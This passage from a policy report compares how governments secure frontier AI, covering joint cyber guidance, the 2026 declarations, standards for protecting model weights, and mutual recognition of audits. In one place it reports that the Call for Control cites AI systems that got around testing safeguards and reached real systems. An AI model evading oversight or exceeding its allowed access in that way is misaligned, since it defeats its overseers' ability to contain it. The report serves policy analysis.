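| South Korea | Systems above 10^26 operations that meet two further conditions | Risk management throughout the system's life | Ministry can inspect if it suspects a violation | None for AI incidents; 24 hours for breaches of online services | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |

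Illinois will add independent audits in 2028.

The closest thing to a published side-by-side study of the EU's Code and a US state law is METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a safety policy for an imaginary developer and marked which passages came from the Code or the AI Act, which from SB 53 and which from none of these. The August 2025 version drew mainly on the Code. In November METR added SB 53 as a source, along with a section on risk reports for internal use.

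METR's exercise suggests that one policy, drawn mostly from the Code, can serve both jurisdictions. For a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, METR chose RAND's SL3 as the example's security level, which it noted the Code does not prescribe. It also warned that the draft may not fully comply with the rules. The exercise compares what a developer has to write, which helps in judging the paperwork burden, but it did not test whether a company following the policy would be secure. It does not cover New York or Illinois.

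The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a group based mainly at Chinese research institutions, scored 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30% of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study measured whether countries had such arrangements, so a country could score well with a system that would have missed the Medicare breach.

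### Where the real gaps lie

The four elements that Mitch and colleagues identified help distinguish differences in wording from gaps in security. They found that a regime works less well when any element is weak. Their evidence comes from domestic American regimes, so warning another country is not one of the four.

**Institutional capacity** means having a body with the authority, money and expertise to run the regime. Authority and expertise are often held by different bodies. Britain's AISI can test advanced models but cannot give orders. California's emergency office can receive reports, though it was not set up to examine AI developers. The EU's AI Office has legal authority but a small staff. Australia's planned regulator would both carry out evaluations and impose penalties, if the government gives it enough specialists.

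The national rules are most alike in their security requirements. The EU's Code, California and New York all expect large developers to write down how they manage severe risks and then follow the document. They differ on how much protection is enough. The Code describes an attacker to defend against and lists measures, whereas California lets the developer choose its own standard, so two companies could publish similar policies and have very different defences.

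Compliance verification is the weakest element of almost every existing regime. The regimes mostly rely on what developers disclose. The most demanding model of regulation that Mitch and colleagues propose includes audits, in-person inspections and government attempts to break into a developer's systems. They rate this model highest for security and most burdensome for industry, though the ratings are their judgement from case studies and interviews rather than measured results.

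Incident reports are also a form of verification, and they depend on how thoroughly a company looks for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records after the Hugging Face attack. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search and had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide. A developer that kept poor records and never searched them would have had nothing to report, and under most of these rules the reporting period would never have started.

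**Enforcement** varies most on paper, from no penalties in Japan to fines based on worldwide turnover in the EU. After the Medicare breach, the AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that companies this wealthy are almost impossible to fine enough, and called for criminal liability for the people in charge. The Australian review recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model causes harm after it failed to take reasonable steps to stop it. Such an offence could apply even to a company that had avoided looking for incidents, because liability would depend on what it did to prevent them. Australian prosecutors would still need evidence from the company's systems, most of which would probably be in the United States.

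## Joint guidance and political declarations

Governments have agreed on common texts about AI security faster than they have passed compatible laws. Cyber agencies publish joint technical advice, and the G7 has had a code of conduct for developers since 2023. In autumn 2026, three groups of governments issued declarations within eight weeks. None of these texts is legally binding, but legislators have copied parts of the older ones into law.

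### How cyber agencies write guidance together

Usually one or two agencies draft the advice and send it to partners abroad for comments. Each partner then decides whether to add its name and logo, which the agencies call co-sealing. An agency that co-seals a document endorses the advice but doesn't commit to enforcing it, and usually has no power over AI developers. Agencies can therefore sign without a new law or a vote in parliament.

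The series of joint guidance began in November 2023 with the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the American agency CISA led the work, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines, including South Korea and every G7 member. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are among the developers the guidelines are meant for, also contributed.

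The Guidelines are mainly for companies that build AI systems. Before building a system, developers should work out who might attack it and how. They should check their suppliers and keep track of models, data and logs as valuable assets. Once the model is in use, they should protect its weights from direct copying and from attackers who try to reconstruct the model by querying it. They should also compute cryptographic hashes of model files, which show whether anyone has altered them. The underlying principle is that developers take responsibility for their customers' security, since customers often cannot see or fix a model's weaknesses.

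The Guidelines set no level of protection. A developer could follow every recommendation and still have defences that stop only opportunistic hackers.

Most of the later documents are for organisations that use AI or run models someone else has built.

| Document | Lead | Countries that signed | Mainly for | What it means for developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, January 2024 | Australia | Five Eyes, Germany, Israel, Japan, Norway, Singapore, Sweden | Users | Customers may ask how they secure their products |
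| *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, April 2024 | United States | Five Eyes | Organisations running models built by others | Detailed advice on isolating weights, which developers can also use |
| *AI Data Security*, May 2025 | United States | United States, Australia, New Zealand, Britain | Anyone who trains or runs AI | Record where training data came from and use digital signatures to detect tampering |
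| *Principles for the Secure Integration of AI in Operational Technology*, December 2025 | United States and Australia | Five Eyes, Germany, Netherlands | Operators of industrial systems, such as power plants | Customers may ask what AI their products contain |

None of these documents is binding, and neither is the joint statement the Five Eyes issued in June 2026. Such advice can still gain force indirectly if a government department writes it into a contract or a standards body uses its text. Britain based its voluntary code for AI cybersecurity on the 2023 Guidelines, and a European standards body then turned that code into a technical standard.

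### The G7's Hiroshima code

The G7 adopted its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, after talks that began at a summit in Hiroshima. Under the sixth of its eleven items, developers should invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders throughout a system's life. Suggested measures include securing model weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, and storing weights in a secure environment with limited access. Developers should also look for vulnerabilities and consider a programme to detect insider threats.

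Like the Guidelines, the code lets developers decide how strong their defences should be, as long as they are appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. It also encourages companies to share information about incidents with each other and with governments, but sets no deadline.

Support for the code extends well beyond the G7. In 2024 the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group had about 50 member countries, including the United Arab Emirates, according to The National. Members support the code's aims but don't have to write them into law. In April 2026 the leaders of Japan and France reaffirmed the process and agreed to cooperate more closely on safety and security risks from AI models, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

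### What companies tell the OECD

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a voluntary reporting scheme for the Hiroshima code. Companies that develop advanced AI can answer a common questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers.

The security questions follow the code closely. Companies describe how they assess cybersecurity risks, how they store unreleased weights and limit access to them, how often they review these measures, and whether they have an insider threat programme. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to report, along with Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NTT.

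The OECD reviewed the first 20 reports in September 2025 and found that large technology companies generally described more advanced practices than smaller organisations. But the OECD relied on the organisations' own accounts and did not inspect their systems. A company can truthfully report that it restricts access to its model weights without revealing how many employees can copy them.

Published answers to the OECD questionnaire cannot go into much more detail without helping attackers, whereas reports under the EU's Code go to the AI Office, not the public. The OECD scheme is more useful for showing which companies are willing to answer and whether they describe similar practices.

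### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched this declaration on 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The text, as published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that have got around testing safeguards and gained access to real systems. It makes three requests:

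1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with sufficient access.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

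Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at launch, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) put the number of countries at 21. Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore were among the first to sign. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were absent. Japan and South Korea were not on the launch list either.

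The Call asks governments to share incident reports. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed it about two days after his office learned of one such incident, the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about for more than a month. The Call doesn't define a serious incident or specify how soon a government should pass on a report.

The Call does not mention the theft of models. Its request for mandatory testing is oddly addressed to companies, since only a government can make testing mandatory for an unwilling company. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, responded more generally to world leaders' appeals at the UN that week. In the institute's *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building but added that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

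### The Paris Call for AI safety and security

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together political leaders, AI executives and researchers to follow up on talks at the G7's June summit in Évian. The meeting ended with the Paris Call, which both governments and companies signed.

Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) takes its list of signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office. The six governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also signed.

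Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan among the first governments to endorse the declaration, but Japan is not on the Canadian list. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in the meeting and said afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain's prime minister and the US Treasury secretary also took part, but neither government signed.

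The fullest account of the commitments is in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which draws on a statement from the French presidency. Developers of advanced models undertake to:

- tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks;
- let qualified independent experts evaluate the models;
- establish ways to interrupt a model's operation;
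- strengthen their internal oversight.

Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Together, the signatories plan a common framework for evaluating models and a public repository for non-sensitive results. They also agree to improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents, including cybersecurity incidents and possible losses of control, and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

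None of these commitments specifies how developers should protect their model weights. The theft of a frontier model could reasonably count as a serious cybersecurity incident, which signatories would be expected to report. But Libnanews pointed out that the French statement included no timetable or penalties.

The list of companies is also less impressive than its length suggests. BetaKit noted that Google and Meta had not signed. Amazon is also missing, so half the members of the Frontier Model Forum are absent. Some signatories, such as Synthesia, which makes video avatars, are not frontier developers.

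Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had already accepted the EU Code's deadlines for reporting incidents to the AI Office. For them, the Paris Call could widen the set of recipients. Canada has no law that requires developers to report incidents involving their models, so it would gain the most if the early warnings arrived.

### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States led the third declaration through Pax Silica, a group it founded with several partners in December 2025 to make AI supply chains more secure. By June 2026 Pax Silica had 24 members, according to a Financial Times report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Until then the group had worked mainly through statements of principle, as ABC Color reported in *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026).

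Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The State Department's announcement, printed in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), names the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported nine signatories. The State Department's list is better evidence because the EconoTimes article appeared on the day of the signing and did not list the countries.

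The number of signatories may have grown since. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

This is the only one of the three declarations that deals directly with theft. The signatories agree that it is important to protect "sensitive technologies", which include software and knowledge whose theft would give hostile actors "a meaningful military or intelligence advantage". Model weights and training methods fit that description, although the text mentions neither. They also agree to protect critical infrastructure, such as the ports, energy systems and communications networks that AI supply chains depend on.

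The commitments are much less substantial than the definitions. The signatories call protection a shared endeavour, repeat that cooperation on enforcing their "respective policies" is important, and resolve to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, including one on AI security and resilience. The declaration sets no security level and does not require developers to do or report anything. The phrase "respective policies" also leaves each government with its own rules, which for the United States include export controls.

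### Which governments signed what

The table shows the three declarations at launch.

| | Call for Control | Paris Call | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 20 countries and the European Commission | 6 | 10 |
| Companies | None | 10 | None |
| Main danger | AI systems that escape control | Misuse and loss of control | Theft, hostile acquisition and disrupted supply chains |
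| Theft of models | Not mentioned | Could count as a serious cyber incident | Covered by the definition of sensitive technologies |
| Incident reports | Governments should share them | Signatories will improve them | None |
| Next step | Explore an international institution | Common evaluation framework and study of a cooperation mechanism | Working groups |

No government signed both the Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration at launch. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call for Control and the San Francisco Declaration. The Netherlands had signed the Paris Call and the Call for Control, so it would have signed all three if it joined the San Francisco Declaration as Helberg expected.

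Even the Five Eyes countries did not all sign the same declarations. Canada signed the Call for Control and the Paris Call, while Britain and the United States signed only the San Francisco Declaration. Australia signed the Call for Control and the San Francisco Declaration, and New Zealand signed none of the three.

Politics probably explains more of this division than the content does, because a government could want to prevent both escapes and thefts. France has been one of the sharpest critics of Pax Silica, which it described as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited by Global Times. The US administration has been wary of international texts that might lead to regulation.

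### Pledges that became law

Model weight security is the clearest case of a promise turning into law. In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased weights. Three months later, the G7 included a similar promise in the Hiroshima code.

Recital 115 of the EU's AI Act later repeated the code's list of weights, algorithms, servers and data sets almost word for word, along with its examples of operational security and controls on physical and digital access. The match is too close to be a coincidence, so the code helps explain what "adequate" cybersecurity means in the Act's binding Article 55.

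California went further in 2025 by including the protection of unreleased weights in the main text of SB 53. The legal duty is narrower than the original promise because each company chooses its own measures, but the state can now fine a company that doesn't follow the measures it chose.

SB 53 also built on a promise made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Of those 20 companies, only the twelve listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* published one. The California legislature wrote in SB 53 that major developers had made such frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them were reporting enough. The companies that kept the promise had shown that publishing a framework was practical, and the shortcomings of the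 others gave legislators a reason to require it.

### Pledges that lapsed

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest AI models to report how they physically and digitally protected the model weights. The department proposed a permanent reporting rule in 2024 but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. California's version of the requirement has lasted because it is a statute, which a new governor could not cancel alone.

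Governments also let a promise from the Seoul summit lapse. The EU and 27 countries, including the United States and Britain, had agreed to develop proposals for thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would become severe, and to do so before the next summit, in Paris.

The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no such thresholds, and the partners publicly disagreed over whether to sign it. Fifty-eight countries signed, including China (Canadian Prime Minister's Office, 2025), but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation", and the British government cited the "national interest", according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. Governments still had not agreed on what capability thresholds should be when the Call for Control referred to them in September 2026.

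### Speed and hidden disagreement

Supporters of soft agreements value their speed. The Call for Control appeared two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, while Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still not law a year after it was introduced. Companies can also sign a declaration, but not a treaty.

Soft agreements also require less trust, which is scarce among allies. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* calls for coalitions and compatible standards, but it also describes fears abroad that the United States could switch off AI systems to force a diplomatic concession. A government with that fear may still join a working group it can leave at any time.

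Critics reply that partners can agree quickly because they leave out what they disagree about. The San Francisco Declaration, for example, uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", with a footnote saying that some participants take this to mean "artificial intelligence". That difference is harmless, but a similar difference over "serious incident" would do harm. The Medicare breach might qualify under the EU's Code but would not under California's law. Governments could all promise to share reports of serious incidents and still leave the affected country uninformed because each applied its own definition.

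Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, makes a different criticism. He told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the Paris Call, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. What happened with the Seoul promises partly supports him, since several companies ignored them until legislators intervened. But the legislators had wording to copy only because companies and governments had already agreed on it.

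The specificity of a promise seems to matter more than the number of governments that sign it. "Protect unreleased weights from insiders" was clear enough to put into a statute, but "develop thresholds" left the thresholds themselves to be decided later. Among the declarations of autumn 2026, the Paris Call comes closest to producing something legislators could use. Participants at the meeting prioritized common standards for assessing and reporting serious incidents, which a government could write into its own law. The San Francisco Declaration could lead to a similar standard for preventing theft if its working group on security agreed on minimum protections for model weights, but the group is still only a proposal.

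## Common technical standards and mutual recognition

A technical standard could supply the detail that political declarations leave out. It has to go through five stages before two governments can use it to rely on each other's checks. Someone drafts it, a standards body adopts it, a law or contract refers to it, an auditor assesses companies against it, and another country accepts the auditor's result. Britain's code of practice for AI cybersecurity has clearly completed the first two stages.

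### From a British code to a European standard

Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, drafted its *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025) with the National Cyber Security Centre and published it in January 2025. The code says that DSIT would submit the text to ETSI, a standards body based in France. ETSI is one of only three bodies that the EU recognises as writers of European standards. It has more than 900 members from over 60 countries, including companies, universities and governments (ETSI, 2026).

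ETSI made it possible for countries where Britain has no authority to adopt the British text. In return, Britain gave up some control over the wording, because the ministry promised to rewrite its code to match ETSI's version.

ETSI first issued the text as a technical specification, which no country has to adopt. It then made the specification a European Standard, EN 304 223, after a vote by national standards bodies. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) records the adoption on 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish EN 304 223 as a national standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it.

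EN 304 223 harmonises technical standards but not laws, so a company in Estonia can ignore it without breaking any rule. In the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the field for EU directives or regulations that the standard supports reads "None".

### How a standard gains legal force

In the EU, the Commission asks the standards bodies to write a standard to support a particular law. If the result is satisfactory, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it must prove that it does. The process is slow. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, came into force in December 2024, and the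 first European standard to support it appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

For the AI Act, the Commission requested standards mainly from the other two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Its 2023 request covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which have their own cybersecurity requirement. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, gave companies provisional advice in its *Conformity assessment guideline* while those standards were pending.

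The 2023 request does not cover systemic-risk models, so for them the Code of Practice still stands in for a European standard.

A country outside the EU can write a European standard into its own law. Britain published a code for connected household devices in 2018, ETSI turned it into a standard, EN 303 645, and Britain made three of the standard's requirements compulsory in April 2024. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* reports that Australia followed in March 2026 with mandatory rules for smart devices based on the same standard. The British code took more than seven years to become Australian law, even though the rules deal with problems as simple as default passwords.

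American standards more often become binding through contracts. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is voluntary for most companies, but federal procurement rules require some government contractors to apply it, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. A government that buys AI services could impose security requirements this way without a new statute, but only on companies that want its business.

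### What the standards require for model weights

The 13 principles in EN 304 223 cover an AI system from design to disposal. Only one provision mentions model weights, and it requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where weights could be confidential. ETSI doesn't specify what the protections should be proportionate to, which leaves the provision as open to interpretation as the AI Act's requirement for "adequate" cybersecurity.

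Other provisions protect weights indirectly. Developers must keep an inventory of their assets, separate development environments from the rest of the company, and limit attacks through the interfaces they offer to customers. They must also publish cryptographic hashes for any model components they pass on. The ETSI standard covers companies that use their own models internally, which the AI Act may or may not do. It recommends that developers use independent security testers but does not require it.

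ETSI's more recent work applies a little more directly to the machines that hold model weights. In June 2026, ETSI released a security baseline for the computing platforms on which companies train and run models, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026).

NIST is adapting its general catalogue of controls to AI. It calls the adapted selections "overlays" and is writing them one use at a time. In January 2026 it circulated an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies (NIST, 2026). Another overlay is meant for AI developers, but NIST (2025) said that mapping controls to its guidance for developers would depend on resources. NIST says organisations may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like. This makes an overlay easy to adopt, but saying that an organisation follows one does not show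 which controls it has in place unless a contract or law fixes the selection.

A separate NIST draft, SP 800-239, covers AI data centres and came out of the Trump administration's plan for technical standards for high-security centres. NIST took comments on it until 25 September 2026. According to Mondaq, the draft contains a reference design, an analysis of threats and gaps, and basic recommendations, and it emphasises the duties of data-centre operators more than those of model owners. It could eventually matter a great deal for protecting model weights, because it covers the buildings where they are stored.

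Researchers have produced the most detailed lists of security controls. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls adapted from NIST's catalogue. They address 31 of the more feasible attack routes, and RAND designed them so that a company could put them in place within six to 12 months. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is still the fullest text on defence against top-priority state operations.

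| Document | Status | Protection for weights | Attacker it plans for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European Standard, voluntary | "Proportionate protections" | No level specified |
| NIST overlays and data-centre draft | In development, voluntary | Controls that each organisation selects; recommendations for data centres | Threat analysis, but no security level like RAND's |
| European standards for the AI Act | In development | Written for high-risk systems, not frontier models | Not set for frontier models |
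| RAND's SL3 controls | Research proposal | 262 controls | Organised crime and insiders |
| SL5 draft | Research draft | Detailed controls, including hardware and staff vetting | Top-priority state operations |

None of the official standards appears to specify how to protect frontier model weights against state attackers. NIST has requirements for defending against persistent, well-resourced attackers, but it wrote them for contractors that hold sensitive government information. An ally that wanted a standard for SL4 or SL5 would have to start from research drafts.

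### How an auditor would check compliance

A standard needs a companion document that describes the tests, because two auditors can read the same requirement and test different things. ETSI published one alongside EN 303 645, its standard for connected devices. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security credits the companion document with making test results comparable, as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI's consumer IoT cybersecurity 'conformance assessments'*.

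EN 304 223 refers to a similar document, TS 104 216. In January 2026, the industry group techUK described TS 104 216 as still in development (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*). Even with a good test method, if a requirement is vague, an auditor still has to decide what a word like "proportionate" means for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

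Auditors need checking too. In most fields, a national accreditation body examines whether an auditing firm is competent and independent of the companies it assesses. Without this accreditation, regulators give the firm's certificates little weight.

A certificate for an AI system can go out of date within weeks, because the developer may retrain the model, move the weights to a new data centre or give an agent access to them. *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains ETSI's method for continuous auditing, TS 104 008. The company first converts its obligations into measurable thresholds. Software then collects evidence, such as logs and test results, and compares it with the thresholds. A new cycle starts at fixed intervals or after an event such as a model update. The company can review the results itself or share them with outside auditors.

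This could suit weight security quite well, because software can check whether the number of people with access has grown or someone has copied a file. The weakness is that the company produces the evidence. An intruder who controls the logging system, or a company anxious to pass, could alter the logs, so outside auditors would still need to inspect the systems directly.

A market for AI audits already exists, but it has developed around questions other than security. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI), Britain's national standards body, launched schemes for biometrics, the performance of language models and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). An auditor who can measure how accurately a model answers questions may not know how to detect espionage in a data centre. Even for high-risk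 AI systems, where the AI Act prescribes conformity assessments, Jacobs, Kuch and Deu question whether several of the procedures are suitable (*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*).

### Mutual recognition, step by step

Suppose Britain and Canada each required developers to reach SL3 and wanted to accept each other's certificates. They would need to:

1. **Compare requirements.** Officials would go through both sets of controls and agree which differences affect the level of protection.
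2. **Name trusted assessors.** Each government would accredit its own auditing firms and give the other a list.
3. **Review each other.** British experts would watch a Canadian firm carry out a real assessment, and Canadian experts would do the same in Britain. They would repeat the exercise every few years.
4. **Publish accepted certificates.** A shared list would state which systems and which versions each certificate covered.
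5. **Keep a right to suspend.** Either government could stop accepting certificates from an assessor that had become careless, or from the whole scheme.

Without the third step, recognition would be blind trust, though the first step usually gets the most attention. Canada could read Britain's requirements online, but it could find out how strictly a British auditor applied them only by watching one work.

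Article 39 of the AI Act provides a basis for mutual recognition because it lets the EU authorise assessors from countries with which it has concluded an agreement. But the article concerns high-risk systems, and the Act has no third-party certificate for the security of systemic-risk models, so the EU has no such certificate for a partner to recognise.

### The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement

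Governments already recognise each other's security certificates for IT products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States signed the first version of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement in 1998, and it now has more than 30 members. The Common Criteria are a shared method for describing and testing a product's security functions. Some members issue certificates, while others only accept them.

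The arrangement follows the five steps closely. Licensed laboratories test products, and a national authority reviews their work and issues the certificate. A country that wants to issue certificates must first let experts from other members observe it, and reviews continue after it is admitted. Certified products go on a public list. A manufacturer can therefore pay for one evaluation and use it in many countries. Members have issued thousands of certificates.

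Members have trusted each other's certificates less at higher assurance levels. There are seven levels, and a higher one means a more thorough evaluation, which does not necessarily mean that the product can resist a stronger attacker. Members originally recognised certificates up to level 4, but in 2014 they cut general recognition to level 2. They kept recognition up to level 4 only for product types with detailed common requirements written by experts from several countries, because they wanted results that another laboratory could reproduce. Some European countries recognise higher levels among themselves.

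A member may also decline to recognise a certificate when the product will protect classified information, which is the case where foreign intelligence services become the main concern.

A certificate covers a particular version of a product in a particular configuration, and a demanding evaluation can take more than a year. By then the manufacturer may be selling a newer version. Frontier developers change their systems much faster than firewall makers do.

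Certification has also missed serious flaws. In 2017 researchers discovered that widely used security chips from Infineon, some of them certified at high levels, generated encryption keys that attackers could break. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. Under mutual recognition, an assessor's mistake carries over to every country that accepts the certificate.

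Britain, a founding member of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, stopped issuing certificates in 2019 and now only accepts those issued by other members. A country can evidently benefit from its partners' certificates without paying to issue its own. If most countries did this for frontier AI, there would soon be few trusted assessors left.

### Security labels for connected devices

In October 2021 Singapore and Finland agreed to recognise each other's security labels for consumer devices, such as smart cameras and baby monitors. Both schemes draw on EN 303 645. Singapore's has four levels. The lower two rely mainly on the manufacturer's declaration, while the upper two involve laboratory tests of the product. Singapore treats a device with the Finnish label as meeting level 3, and Finland accepts Singaporean labels from that level up, so a manufacturer can avoid a second round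 of tests.

A year later Singapore made a similar agreement with Germany, but placed the German label at level 2. Germany's scheme also uses the European standard, but it relies largely on the manufacturer's own declaration, whereas Finland requires an outside check. The two schemes have much the same requirements, but Singapore gave them different credit because they verify compliance differently.

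That approach would transfer well to frontier AI. Britain could accept an outside audit of SL3 under one country's scheme as equivalent to its own, and give less credit to a developer's self-assessment under a second country's scheme without rejecting that scheme altogether.

The agreement is limited in scope. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the underlying standard protects against elementary attacks on basic design weaknesses. The labels are also mostly voluntary, so a mistake has minor consequences. From December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties start to apply, a Singaporean manufacturer selling in Finland will have to meet EU law regardless of its label, because an agreement with a Finnish agency does not bind the EU.

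### The UK-Canada partnership

On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security during a visit to London by Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. The text, in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), sets three priorities:

- work on security standards, including interoperable ones "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices";
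- better exchange of information, with Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports;
- closer technical cooperation, with regular exchanges on capabilities and risks, and possibly staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The first priority departs from the original partnership, announced in May 2024, which concerned research and testing. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* promised secondments, shared expertise and access to computing power.

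Canada and the United Kingdom want "recognition" of appropriate security *practices*, but the term is ambiguous. It could mean that Canada accepts British audit certificates, or merely that companies in both countries know what good practice looks like. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) uses the same wording. The statement names no standard, assessor or deadline, and mentions only identifying priority areas for future work on common international standards.

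Canada and the UK already have some of the arrangements needed for mutual recognition. In February 2026 their national standards bodies extended their cooperation agreement to 2028, under the technical-barriers chapter of the countries' trade agreement, according to BSI's *Canada–UK standards bodies extend cooperation to 2028* (2026). EN 304 223 would be an obvious starting text, since it grew from British work and Canada endorsed the 2023 Guidelines behind it. But it would have to become much more specific before certification against it could give Canada any assurance about the security of model weights.

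The standards themselves show little sign of progress. Asianet Newsable reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told an Indian news agency on 3 December that Britain would use its G20 engagement to seek common technical standards and would work on them with India. A G20 standard would cover more countries than one agreed with Canada, but it would also have to satisfy China and Russia, and Britain would not trust either country to audit the protection of model weights.

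Mutual recognition is difficult partly because neither country yet requires frontier developers to meet a security standard, so neither has a certificate for the other to recognise. They could agree on the test method first and add legal duties later, which would avoid reconciling two sets of rules after companies had adapted to them.

### California's equivalence clause

One government can accept another's rules as equivalent to its own without the other doing the same. California's SB 53, for example, lets the state accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own, and the federal government does not have to do anything in return.

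California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the incident-reporting section of SB 53. The document must set reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require a report to California. A developer can then declare to the office that it will follow the federal standard, and the state treats it as complying with the SB 53 section as long as it meets that standard.

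If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also violates California law, so the state can still punish it despite giving up its own reporting rule. The state must also revoke the designation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions, for example because a new administration weakens it.

The clause seems not to have been used. The most obvious candidate would be a federal law on frontier incident reporting, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. Guidance documents also qualify, but the October demand by the Super Intelligence Force would be a poor candidate. Its deadline, "immediately", is stricter than 15 days, but without a published definition of an incident, the state could not easily show that the federal demand covers the same events.

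California cannot designate a foreign rule under this clause. If a developer reported a stolen model to the EU's AI Office within five days, that report would not count in California, even where both laws required one. A legislature could adopt a similar clause that covers named foreign laws, but it would have to add a duty to send the report to the home authority. California can do without its own copy only because it expects the federal government to inform it.

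### Which preconditions exist

*Measurable levels* exist up to about SL3. Auditors can check RAND's 262 controls, and the attacker described in the EU's Code is close to the one SL3 is meant to stop, so comparing SL3 with European requirements would be fairly easy. Higher levels are harder to measure. The SL5 draft has not been through a standards body, and no laboratory can stage the attack SL5 is meant to stop, an operation by 1,000 specialists over several years. Countries found it hard to reproduce each other's evaluations even of a firewall.

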